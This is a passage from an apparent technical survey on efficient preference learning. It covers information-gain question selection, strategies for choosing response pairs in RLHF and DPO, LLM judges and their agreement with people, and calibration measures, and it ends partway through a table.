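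A description of someone's whole taste in films also contains details that will never affect a recommendation. *VISTA* (2026), a system that learns people's values from surveys, addresses this by scoring each question on how much the answer would reveal about the person's responses to a chosen set of later items. It selects from existing survey questions and doesn't write its own. It stops when the highest score among the remaining questions falls below a set fraction of the highest score at the start, so some people answer more questions than others.

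### Free answers or fixed options

BED-LLM limits people to fixed options because the information-gain formula needs a probability for every possible answer. The model can supply these for five options, but free text allows unlimited answers, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that the calculation would then need an approximation from samples.

Free answers can give the learner more information, though. A choice between two options carries at most 1 bit, while a sentence can rule out many possibilities at once and include things no one thought to ask about. When GPT-4 made the predictions in Handa and colleagues' study, open-ended questions did far better than pairwise ones, including those OPEN chose by information gain. Open-ended questions also did well in GATE's article test.

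The best combination overall was OPEN's pairwise questions with its Bayesian predictor. The study could not test open-ended questions with the same predictor, because OPEN's update accepts only a choice between two options, so it is unclear whether pairwise questions would do better if both formats had equally good predictors. GPT-4 was poor at combining a series of answers, and a model that does this better could make open-ended questions more competitive.

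The open-ended questions also annoyed some participants. One complained that the chatbot kept asking the same question in the same way, and another that it seemed to have its own "agenda". The transcripts supported these complaints. Just telling the model in its prompt to explore new areas does not guarantee that it will.

*MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025) combines the two formats to plan driving routes. The person first describes what they want, for instance a safe and scenic drive with no hurry. A language model converts this into weights on ten qualities, such as speed, safety and scenery. The person then compares pairs of routes and can add a written explanation. Each comparison updates the weights through the Bradley–Terry model.

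In tests with simulated people, the written instructions were almost enough to get the relative weights right, and further comparisons barely changed them. Prediction accuracy kept improving, though, so Mahmud and colleagues suggest that comparisons mostly help to set how strong the preferences are. A method that used only comparisons began to catch up in accuracy as the number of answers grew, so the text was most useful early on. It may also make sense in RLHF to use text for the relative weights and comparisons for the strength of preferences. The usual reward-model loss accepts only choices, so a developer who collects free text needs a separate step to use it.

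### Where the question writers fail

Some failures start before the model writes a question, when it lists what the person might want. Language models tend to be overconfident in a few hypotheses. When Choudhury and colleagues sampled 200 guesses at a celebrity after two answers in 20 Questions, the guesses were concentrated on a handful of famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. A learner that considers only a few people will ask questions to tell them apart, and may soon become certain of the wrong one. BED-LLM reduces the problem by prompting for a varied list in a single request and giving every candidate equal probability, but this discards any accurate information the model has about which candidates are more likely.

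The hypotheses can also contradict earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had learned that the target was a man associated with civil rights or social justice, yet its 15 suggestions included Angela Davis and Rosa Parks. Choudhury and colleagues found that such mistakes became more common as the conversation grew, even with stronger models such as GPT-4o. They suspect that little in the model's training data resembles a particular person's answers, so the model has to learn them from the conversation alone.

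BED-LLM's filter, which removes hypotheses that contradict the answers, works better for facts than for preferences. Suppose a rater who likes short answers picks the long one 10% of the time, as in the earlier examples. The correct hypothesis gives that choice a probability of 0.1, which is below the 0.2 threshold, so BED-LLM discards the hypothesis after a single slip. Over five such questions, the chance of at least one slip is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Bayes' rule alone would only reduce the hypothesis's weight, and later answers could restore it. A system for real raters would probably need a less strict filter.

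Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how well language models update their beliefs in 20 Questions and in ProteinWorld, an invented laboratory where the researchers can calculate the correct probabilities. Models that answered without reasoning generally violated Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the correct probabilities exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could run code, they also closely approximated the probabilities in cases that have no exact solution. Filbry and colleagues suggest that current systems for tracking beliefs outside the model may be unnecessary.

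That would remove much of the reason for BED-LLM's filter, but ProteinWorld specifies the starting probabilities and the rules that generate each result. For a person's tastes, a model has to guess both. If it misjudges how often a fan of slow films would pick option B, it can reach the wrong conclusion even when its arithmetic is correct.

Other questions fail because they are too vague to answer or ask for a choice between things that are too alike. Choosing questions by information gain rules some of these out, but only when the model predicts that the answer would be noisy. Searching for uncertain cases can produce more unanswerable questions. In the MAPLE route-planning test, simulated people could answer about 64% of randomly chosen pairs, but only 43% of the pairs the learner was most uncertain about.

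MAPLE therefore has a language model screen the most promising questions, using the person's earlier comments about which ones were difficult. The best screener they tested, Gemini 1.5 Pro, passed 72% of the answerable questions and 38% of the unanswerable ones. With 43% of questions answerable to begin with, the expected share among those that pass is

(0.43 × 0.72) / (0.43 × 0.72 + 0.57 × 0.38) = 0.59,

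and Mahmud and colleagues measured 0.58. The screener only helps if it passes answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. A small model, Mistral-7B, passed 65% of the answerable questions and 70% of the unanswerable ones, so it would have made the selection worse. In a second test, with a robot doing household tasks, only about a fifth of the questions were answerable. Even with screening, 30 questions produced just two or three extra answers.

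People may also skip questions that they could answer but find tedious. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) allows for this by weighting the information gain by the estimated chance of getting a response. If a detailed question would yield 0.8 bits but only half of people answer it, its expected gain is 0.4 bits. A simpler question that would yield 0.5 bits and that 90% of people answer has an expected gain of 0.45 bits, so it is the better choice.

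### Training a model to ask well

BED-LLM took more than five times as long as plain prompting to play the 100 animal games. Several 2026 projects try to avoid this delay by doing the calculations during training, so that the finished model writes a good question straight away.

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on 20 Questions. From the same point in a game, the model produced several continuations of three questions each. The reward combined the expected information gain of the first question with a bonus for guessing the target within those three questions. Training made the higher-scoring continuations more likely. The models rarely made specific guesses at first, so the researchers began training without the information-gain reward and added it later.

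The training more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but it raised that of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 points on animals and 1.8 on plants. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four tests and cost over 25 times less to run. Hartmann and colleagues also found that BED-LLM did substantially worse than plain prompting in the 14-billion-parameter animal test. BED-LLM never lowered the success rate in Choudhury and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage seems to depend more on the model and the setup than those experiments suggest.

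*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also addresses the weakness of choosing one question at a time. It trains the reasoning a model does before it asks a question, and rewards the information gained over several steps. It computes the reward with probabilities from a source separate from the model being trained. Hartmann and colleagues instead used the hypotheses and probabilities of the model they were training, so its errors could distort its reward.

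It is unclear how well the skill transfers to new subjects. Hartmann and colleagues' smaller model improved on a medical diagnosis benchmark it was not trained on. But *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained a language model on the questions of a Bayesian agent that maximises information gain, and found no such transfer to a task left out of training. Developers should probably expect to test a question writer on a new subject before using it there, and perhaps to retrain it.

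## Choosing which model responses to compare in training

In RLHF, the candidates are usually the language model's own responses to a prompt, so developers rarely need another model to invent them. The learner picks two responses to show a rater. The label on that pair can train a reward model or, with DPO, the language model itself. Recent studies disagree about which pairs to pick, partly because they use the labels differently.

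### Uncertain pairs and constant updating

Asghari and colleagues compared four versions of RLHF on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. A simulated rater, rather than people, chose between responses. The rater was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses, converted the difference in scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, and drew a choice at random with that probability. The same rater also evaluated the finished models. A model's win rate is the average probability that the rater prefers its responses to those of the starting model, over 1,000 prompts kept out of training.

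The four versions were:

- Offline RLHF collects every choice on responses from the starting model, fits the reward model once, and then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 choices, then samples responses from the improved language model.
- Online RLHF makes a small update to both models after every 64 choices. The rater sees two responses picked at random from sixteen.
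- Information-directed exploration also updates after every 64 choices, but the rater sees the pair with the most uncertain prediction.

The last version uses an epistemic neural network to identify where the reward model lacks data. This kind of network has an extra input that selects one of several versions of its output. Here that input is a whole number from 0 to 100, where 0 gives the ordinary score and each other number gives the score from one member of an ensemble of 100.

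Each ensemble member combines two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the choices. On kinds of responses that the choices cover, the trained network learns to cancel out the fixed one, so the members come to agree. On other kinds, the fixed networks still make the members' scores differ. The members share the main body of one language model and together add well under 5% to its parameters.

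One round of training has six steps:

1. For each of 64 prompts, sample 16 responses. Each next token (a word or part of a word) comes from the five most likely, so the responses vary.
2. For each of the 120 possible pairs, calculate the choice probability from all 100 members, then the variance of those probabilities.
3. Send the pair with the highest variance to the simulated rater.
4. Update the reward model on the 64 choices.
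5. Update the language model, using the reward model's predictions. The training pairs for each prompt are the pair that the rater saw and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses.
6. Sample 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and train on the extremes again. This needs no new choices.

In steps 5 and 6, the strength of the update for response Y against response Y′ is P(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε. Asghari and colleagues call ε the affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 90% chance of beating Y′. Without ε, the update makes Y more likely and Y′ less likely, each with a strength of 0.4. If ε were 0.05, the strengths would be 0.45 for Y and −0.35 for Y′. They found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed, and that adding the nudge prevented the collapse without the lower learning rate otherwise needed.

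Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF trained on 200,000 choices while using fewer than 20,000. Two changes contributed to this tenfold gain. The gain from offline to online RLHF comes from constant updating, the nudge and the extra training on extremes. The gain from online RLHF to information-directed exploration comes from pair selection. Asghari and colleagues plot all four versions and describe both gains as enormous, but they give a figure only for the two combined, so the tenfold gain should not be credited to better pairs alone.

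They also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million choices matching a billion under offline RLHF. This is an extrapolation, since the experiment had only 200,000 training prompts. They fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

to each method, where w is the win rate after n choices and b sets how fast the remaining losses shrink. The projected gain depends heavily on the ratio of the two values of b. Starting from a tenfold gain at 20,000 choices, a ratio of 2.2 gives a gain of about 1,100-fold at a million, but a ratio of 1.8 gives only about 230-fold.

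The selected pairs are easier to judge. Besides the drinking-water prompt, Asghari and colleagues describe one that asked for the main reason an article gave for Executive Order 6102, a 1933 US order on gold hoarding. The least informative pair ("infomin") was two nearly identical sentences. In the most informative pair ("infomax"), both responses gave the same reason, but one added background on the gold standard and the Depression while the other quoted the article. A choice between them would show what kind of support people want for an answer.

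Asghari and colleagues produced these examples with an ensemble that had not yet been trained on any choices. Its members disagreed only because they started with different random weights, so at that stage the rule probably only finds responses that the language model represents differently.

### Other rules for picking a pair

Many other rules come from research on dueling bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly picks two options, sees only which one wins, and tries to find the best quickly. Some use confidence bounds, and others use Thompson sampling, in which the learner draws one plausible score for each response and picks the response with the highest draw. The learner therefore picks an uncertain response with about the same probability it assigns to that response being the best. Double Thompson sampling repeats the draw to pick a second response.

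Melikidze and colleagues compared three dueling-bandit rules with two of their own, which aim to pair responses that differ widely in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) picks the response that scores highest in one random draw of the scores and the response that scores lowest in another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest quality gap that the confidence bounds allow.

Suppose the plausible scores for four responses are 1.8 to 2.2 for A, 1.3 to 2.1 for B, −1.5 to 1.5 for C and −2.3 to −1.7 for D. A and B are good, D is bad, and C's quality is uncertain. The last row of the table shows a rule from Zhao and Jun.

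| Rule | What it looks for | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|
| InfoMax | The widest range of possible choice probabilities | B and C |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that might be the best | A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| DRTS | A probable best and a probable worst | Usually A and D |
| DeltaUCB | The largest gap that is still plausible | A and D |
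| Remaining uncertainty | The pair whose winner is least settled | A and B |

InfoMax in this table uses confidence bounds, unlike the variance rule of the same name. The gap between B and C could be anywhere from −0.2 to 3.6, so the chance that a rater picks B could be as low as 45% or as high as 97%. For A and D, the range is only 97% to 99%. The large-gap rules therefore choose a pair whose winner is already nearly certain.

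### Large gaps in ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues had 30 open-weight models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt. An epistemic neural network with 20 members scored the responses, one of the rules picked a pair, and a judge labelled it. They retrained the network after every 64 prompts. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the differences between scores, so two members could predict every choice identically even if one scored every response ten points higher. The spread of their scores would then look like uncertainty, so a small penalty keeps scores centred on zero.

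Another language model, Qwen 3 235B, judged every comparison in place of a person. It rated each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average was treated as the preferred one. On a benchmark with human labels, its choices matched the labels 62.7% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting datasets of about 60,000 pairs to fine-tune a model with eight billion parameters by DPO and to train a separate reward model. They averaged the fine-tuned model's scores on four tests, covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and general answer quality. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which measures how well reward models recognise better responses. The table shows the gains over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on the four-test average and 0.290 on RewardBench 2. The quality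 gap is the difference between the judge's average ratings of the winning and losing responses.

| Rule | Quality gap | Fine-tuning gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
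| Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

For fine-tuning, the large-gap rules gained over two and a half times as much as random pairs, and all three dueling-bandit rules did worse than random. Double Thompson sampling found excellent responses but paired them with each other. Its losing responses had an average rating of 4.58 out of 5, so DPO was training the model to avoid good answers. InfoMax mostly picked responses from small, older models, whose quality varied so much that the ensemble's predictions for them were uncertain.

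The method in the last row of the table needs no labels. It pairs responses from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and one with 0.6 billion, and assumes that the larger model's response is better. This produced the best data for DPO but by far the worst for reward models, probably because the responses always came from the same two models.

Random pairs did much better in the reward-model test. The lead of the large-gap rules in that test is also less certain than it looks in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DeltaUCB gained an average of 0.282 and DRTS 0.277, about the same as random pairs in the main comparison. Different settings may explain part of the drop. The fine-tuning gains in those repeats were 0.101 and 0.114, still more than twice the gain from random pairs.

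The paper's main claim is that its method can match or beat others with one-sixth of the labelled data. This held for DPO, where models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from the large-gap rules outperformed those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection or the dueling-bandit rules. Reward models needed 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset without active selection, only a third fewer. The method saves labels but not computation, because 30 models have to answer each prompt.

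DRTS's advantage over random pairs was smaller with two alternatives to DPO. With IPO, DRTS gained 0.158 and random pairs gained 0.123. With SimPO, the gains were 0.181 and 0.166, a difference no bigger than the typical variation between repeated runs. When InfoMax was used with IPO, the model's maths score fell from 0.758 to almost zero.

The large-gap rules also need varied candidate responses. When only the 15 largest models supplied responses, DRTS's gain with DPO fell from 0.112 to 0.017. The gain was 0.090 with the five largest and five smallest models. A developer who samples every response from one model, as Asghari and colleagues did, will probably see smaller gaps and benefit less from selecting for them.

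To widen the choice of responses to compare, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to the DPO objective for responses that past comparisons cover poorly. The bonus, an upper confidence bound, discourages the model from abandoning a type of response after only a few bad results.

### The case for near-ties

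Zhao and Jun instead aimed to predict the winner of every pair in a collection with as few labels as possible. Their rule calculates each pair's remaining uncertainty as the half-width of the confidence interval for the score gap minus the size of the estimated gap. The earlier pair with a gap between 1 and 5 has a value of 2 − 3 = −1, so it needs no more labels. The pair with a gap between −0.3 and 0.4 has a value of 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30. The rule sends the rater the pair with the highest value.

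They proved that this can save many labels. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, one with a small score gap ε and the rest with a gap of 1. A rule that always picks the widest interval spreads its labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² labels to determine the winner of every pair. Their rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the two rules need about 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

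In their main test, Zhao and Jun used human choices already recorded in Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, revealing each label only when a selection rule picked that pair. They trained a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, adding 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the layer predicted held-out choices more accurately when their rule picked the pairs than when random selection or any of four other rules did.

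They then used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts, with two other reward models as judges. Their rule did better on average than all five alternatives, although some of the differences could have been due to chance.

These results do not support always choosing the closest pairs. In the test on human choices, a rule that always picked the smallest estimated gap was slow to improve at first. It did far worse than the other rules on an artificial set of 60 clear pairs and 40 near-ties, where a formula supplied the labels. The near-ties were all similar, so the learner learned little about the clear pairs from their labels. The interval width in Zhao and Jun's rule helps to prevent this.

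Near-ties are also a problem because the Bradley–Terry model has no way to represent a tie. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that forcing raters to choose when they see no difference distorts the learned strength of preferences. Suppose a rater sees no difference half the time and otherwise picks A 80% of the time. If they flip a coin for the ties, they pick A 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65% of the time. The reward model then learns a score gap of 0.62, although the choices the rater made when they saw a difference imply a gap of 1.39. Selecting close pairs for comparison makes this distortion more common.

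### Whether the goals explain the disagreement

Pairs whose winner is hard to predict are more useful for training a reward model, because a predictable label adds little information. But a language model trained directly on the labels learns from the responses themselves, so a clear contrast between them is more useful. This would explain why Zhao and Jun favour pairs with an uncertain winner and Melikidze and colleagues favour pairs with large gaps.

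Asghari and colleagues' method fits this explanation because it uses both kinds of pair. The rater sees the most uncertain pair, while the language model also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, using the reward model's prediction of which is preferred. Asghari and colleagues also tried training the language model on choices without a reward model, but could not get competitive results.

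*AERO* (2026) makes a similar division. When a reliable but expensive source provides the label, it chooses one response by Thompson sampling and pairs it with the response that gives the highest variance. When its own ensemble provides the label, it chooses the pair whose winner the ensemble predicts most confidently. In both cases it first removes noisy pairs, which are those whose answer entropy, averaged over the ensemble's members, is above a cutoff. In the earlier examples, this average would be 0.47 bits for the choice between a short and a detailed answer and 1 bit for the two paraphrases, so a cutoff of 0.9 bits would remove only the paraphrases.

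Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical reason why DPO needs contrast between responses. Preference variance is how much the predicted choice probability varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. It is calculated with a single reward model, unlike the variance across an ensemble. If the reward model scores all the responses equally, every probability is 50% and the variance is zero. They proved that the size of a DPO update has an upper limit proportional to the cube root of this variance, so a prompt with an eighth of the variance has half the limit.

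In the experiments, a reward model chose the winning and losing responses. Training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually beat training on a random half, typically by one to three percentage points in win rate. In all six comparisons, it also beat training on the half with the largest gap between any two responses. One terrible response among five creates a large gap, but only four of the ten possible pairs then show a contrast, compared with six when two responses are terrible.

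Guo and colleagues also found that training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, gave a win rate of 37.0%, compared with a peak of 36.5% for the full dataset. They call the labels in this test human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data judged by a model, so the result is weak evidence about human labels.

However, other evidence goes against the explanation. Melikidze and colleagues' large-gap rules did at least as well as random pairs for reward models, even though large-gap pairs had predictable winners. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) found that small-gap pairs were generally better than large-gap or random pairs for repeated rounds of DPO. If only the goals mattered, large gaps should have worked better for DPO there too.

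One possible answer is that the studies measured different gaps. Yang and colleagues used the scores implied by the language model's own probabilities, while Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model. A DPO update, like a reward-model update, shrinks as the model being trained predicts the correct winner with more confidence. The most useful pair for DPO may therefore have a large difference in quality that the language model's probabilities do not yet reflect. None of these studies tested such pairs directly.

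*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) is consistent with this idea. It compared random selection of pairs with an active selection rule in online DPO, using labels from a proxy judge. The active rule filters for uncertainty and then picks the pairs with the largest gap in the model's own implied scores. Random selection was hard to beat. By the same reasoning, many of the pairs the active rule picked would have been ones the model already ranked correctly.

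The best choice of pair may also change during training. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove that some exploration methods can waste comparisons for an extremely long time. If the true scores of three responses are 10, 8 and 0, the best response loses to the worst about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the second-best loses to the worst about once in 3,000. Telling the top two apart by comparing each with the worst would take thousands of labels. If a rater compares the top two directly, the better one wins 88% of the time, so a handful of answers would be enough.

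Comparing two uncertain responses can also fail when the learner needs to know how each compares with a third. Li and Yan address this by sampling one response from the current model and one from the previous version. The previous version improves along with the current model, so the comparisons stay close enough to be informative.

This suggests that large gaps are most useful early in training, when the model still writes many poor responses. Later, most of what remains to be learned is the difference between good responses, where labels are noisier and each provides less information. Based on their results, Yang and colleagues also recommend spending more of the labelling budget in the first rounds of training than in later ones.

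## Predicting which response a person will prefer

Careful selection reduces the number of comparisons that need a label, but each selected pair still takes a rater's time. A preference predictor can label some of these pairs, leaving people to label those where its prediction is uncertain.

### Where AI-generated labels began

The best-known early method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers write a list of principles, such as "don't be racist", and have a language model apply them. The model first critiques and revises its own responses according to a principle. It then compares pairs of responses and chooses the one that fits a principle better, and these choices replace human labels on whether a response is harmless. The procedure draws one principle at a time, so it has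 no rule for which should take priority when two conflict.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is the general name for training on a model's labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, object that such labels carry the preferences of the model that made them, which may differ from those of the people the system is for. In Constitutional AI this is partly intended, since the aim is to follow written principles. A preference predictor, however, is meant to match what people would have chosen.

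### Four ways to get a prediction

The simplest way is to show a language model the prompt and both responses, marked A and B, and ask which is better. Researchers call a model in this role a judge. A developer can read its answer in three ways:

- **Verdict.** The judge writes "A" or "B", often after some reasoning.
- **Token probabilities.** Before writing the verdict, the judge computes a probability for every possible next token. If "A" has 0.56 and "B" has 0.14, then A's share of the two is 0.56/0.70, or 80%.
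- **Repeated samples.** The judge answers ten times, with some randomness in its reasoning. If it picks A eight times, the prediction is 80% for A.

The order of two responses can affect which one a language model judge prefers, so developers often run the judge on both orders and average the results. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both orders raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%.

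A trained reward model is the second kind of predictor. It scores each response, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person will choose one over the other. A reward model needs labels for training, but it learns the standards of the people who gave them, whereas an off-the-shelf judge applies its own. Buyl and colleagues measured which principles won when two principles favoured different responses. The priorities of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed significantly from people's, while those of reward models fine-tuned on human choices matched people's closely.

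A developer can also correct a judge's priorities without retraining it. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and level of detail. It then fitted a weight for each attribute to reference labels, some from people and some from models or benchmarks. This raised average agreement with held-out labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. With 256 labels from each data source, the method did better than fine-tuning on all four judges tested. With the full training set, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. The method needs 174 calls to the judge for each pair, because the judge compares the two responses on each attribute in both orders.

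The third kind of predictor uses what a particular person has said or chosen. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) turns someone's past choices into a written description that goes into the judge's prompt. These descriptions clearly improved the predictions of prompted judges and slightly improved those of reward models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that learns a set of features from everyone's choices and computes each person's score for a response as a weighted sum of those features. For a new person, only the weights need fitting, which takes a few of that person's answers.

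The fourth is a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing a text. Galatolo and Beloucif trained one on up to 500 labelled pairs. It scored each response from 0 to 1, using the activations at the last token from layers near the middle of the model, and predicted that the person would choose the response with the higher score. The probe then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, it matched human choices 57% to 62% of the time. Five judges with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters matched them 47% to 51% of the time, no better than guessing.

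The judges in that test may have done badly partly because of how the researchers read their answers. On HH-RLHF, Mukherjee and Sitaram's judges averaged 58.2% over both orders of the two responses, and probes on the same judges got 55.5%. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the probes scored 63.1% and the judges 61.6%. The gap was much larger on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse response is made to look better. There the probes were right 84.6% of the time and the judges' verdicts 45.6%. Much of that lead came from features such as length, since always picking the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. With the influence of such features removed, the probes still scored 68.6%.

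### The agreement ceiling

No predictor can match raters every time, because raters differ. Liu and colleagues treat a label as the choice of a person drawn at random from the population. If 90% of people prefer response A, the best possible prediction is A, which matches the label 90% of the time. If people split 60/40, the best possible prediction matches only 60% of the time.

In general, if a share p of people would choose A, the best possible guess is right with probability max(p, 1 − p), the larger of the two choice probabilities. Barreto and colleagues derive this by treating prediction as a game in which the player must pick a response before learning who the rater is. The ceiling for a whole dataset is the average of this value over its pairs. If half the pairs split 90/10 and half split 60/40, the ceiling is

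0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

Even a perfect predictor would score only 75% on this dataset. If careless raters chose at random on a fifth of the pairs, it would score 70%.

If a fraction p of people prefer the more popular response in a pair, two random raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². They agree 82% of the time when p is 90% and 52% of the time when p is 60%, or 67% on average if the two kinds of pair are equally common. A predictor can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it always picks the more popular response and a single rater sometimes doesn't.

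Researchers usually know how often raters agree overall but not how they split on each pair. If the agreement rate is a, the ceiling on prediction accuracy lies between a and ½(1 + √(2a − 1)). It reaches the upper end when raters split in the same proportions on every pair. Galatolo and Beloucif cite an agreement rate of about 63% for HH-RLHF and conclude that their probe is close to the ceiling. But that rate puts the ceiling anywhere from 63% to 75%, so the probe may still have considerable room for improvement.

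The highest accuracy a predictor can reach also depends on the dataset. Liu and colleagues estimated the probability that people would choose each response in four preference datasets. Most pairs had no clear winner in three of the datasets, while most pairs in the fourth did. The same predictor could therefore look mediocre on the first three and excellent on the fourth.

The ceiling on accuracy also depends on whether the target is one rater's choice or a majority vote. A majority of three raters picks the more popular response 97% of the time on a 90/10 pair and 65% of the time on a 60/40 pair. With these votes as the target, the ceiling in the example is 81%.

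### Agreement with people, task by task

Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured agreement on different kinds of judgment. In *MKA* (2026), a model marked professional work as passing or failing a list of criteria. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model decided whether chatbot responses broke a given rule. *GDPval* (2025) used a grader based on GPT-5 to compare a model's work with a human professional's on the same task. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a model and 288 people chose the more persuasive of two arguments. Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests included MT-Bench, a set of conversations with chatbots.

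| Judgment | Source | Model with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work meet this criterion? | *MKA* | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| Does the response break this rule? | *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 88.9% |
| Whose professional work is better? | *GDPval* | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| Which chatbot answer is better? | Mukherjee and Sitaram | 69.7% | 64.6% |
| Which argument is more persuasive? | *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 72.0% (majority vote) | 56.0% |

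The questions in the first two rows are narrow, and people nearly always gave the same answer. The other rows are about overall preference, and both kinds of agreement are much lower. The two percentages in the last row are not comparable, because one measures how often the model matched a majority vote and the other measures how often individual people matched each other.

Cao and colleagues found that overall choices are harder partly because people see the same differences between responses but weigh them differently. Seven people judged 23 pairs of responses. Their pairwise agreement was 92.3% on questions about a single attribute, such as which response was more specific, but only 62.1% on overall choices. The researchers had picked 21 of the pairs because models disagreed about them, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary pairs.

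Raw percentages can flatter a judge when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For *MKA*, chance agreement was 57.6%, so κ = (0.962 − 0.576)/(1 − 0.576) = 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tested a much more subjective question, how to improve a user interface, and found a κ of 0.48 between GPT-5.4 and the majority of human votes. κ was 0.59 with the newer GPT-5.5 and 0.72 between human experts. Models have improved since then, so these figures may understate what current judges can do, although the level of agreement between humans still sets a ceiling.

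A judge may also be less reliable on some systems' output than on others'. In *GDPval*, the GPT-5 grader agreed less with experts when it assessed the more capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own writing. Automatic grading is still attractive, because an expert assessment took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 per piece of work.

### Where the confidence comes from

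The three ways of reading a judge also give three kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is what the judge writes when asked, such as "I am 80% sure". Sampled confidence is the share of repeated answers that agree, and computed confidence comes from the token probabilities. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that they are not interchangeable, because a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated statements, or the reverse. Computed confidence also reveals little when a judge reasons at length before its verdict, because the reasoning has usually settled on a winner by the time the judge writes the verdict token.

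Calibration is the agreement between confidence and how often the prediction is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). A researcher sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a judge labels 100 pairs. It has 90% confidence in 60 of them and gets 45 right, or 75%. It has 60% confidence in the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is exactly 60%. Then

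ECE = 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.09.

The result depends on how wide the bins are. The Kuiper statistic avoids bins by sorting the predictions by confidence and keeping a running total of the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) minus the confidence. Its value is the distance between the highest and lowest points of that total. A third measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, and is 0.22 in this example.

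Unlike ECE, the Brier score also rewards a predictor for telling easy pairs from hard ones. If A and B each win half the time, a predictor that gives 50% for every pair has an ECE of zero, even though it gives no information about which response a person will prefer.

In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) compared ways of estimating a judge's confidence on about 10,000 response pairs labeled with human choices. Their own method trains a probe on the judge's activations to predict whether its verdict is right. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) for two of the judges (lower is better).

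| Source of confidence | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
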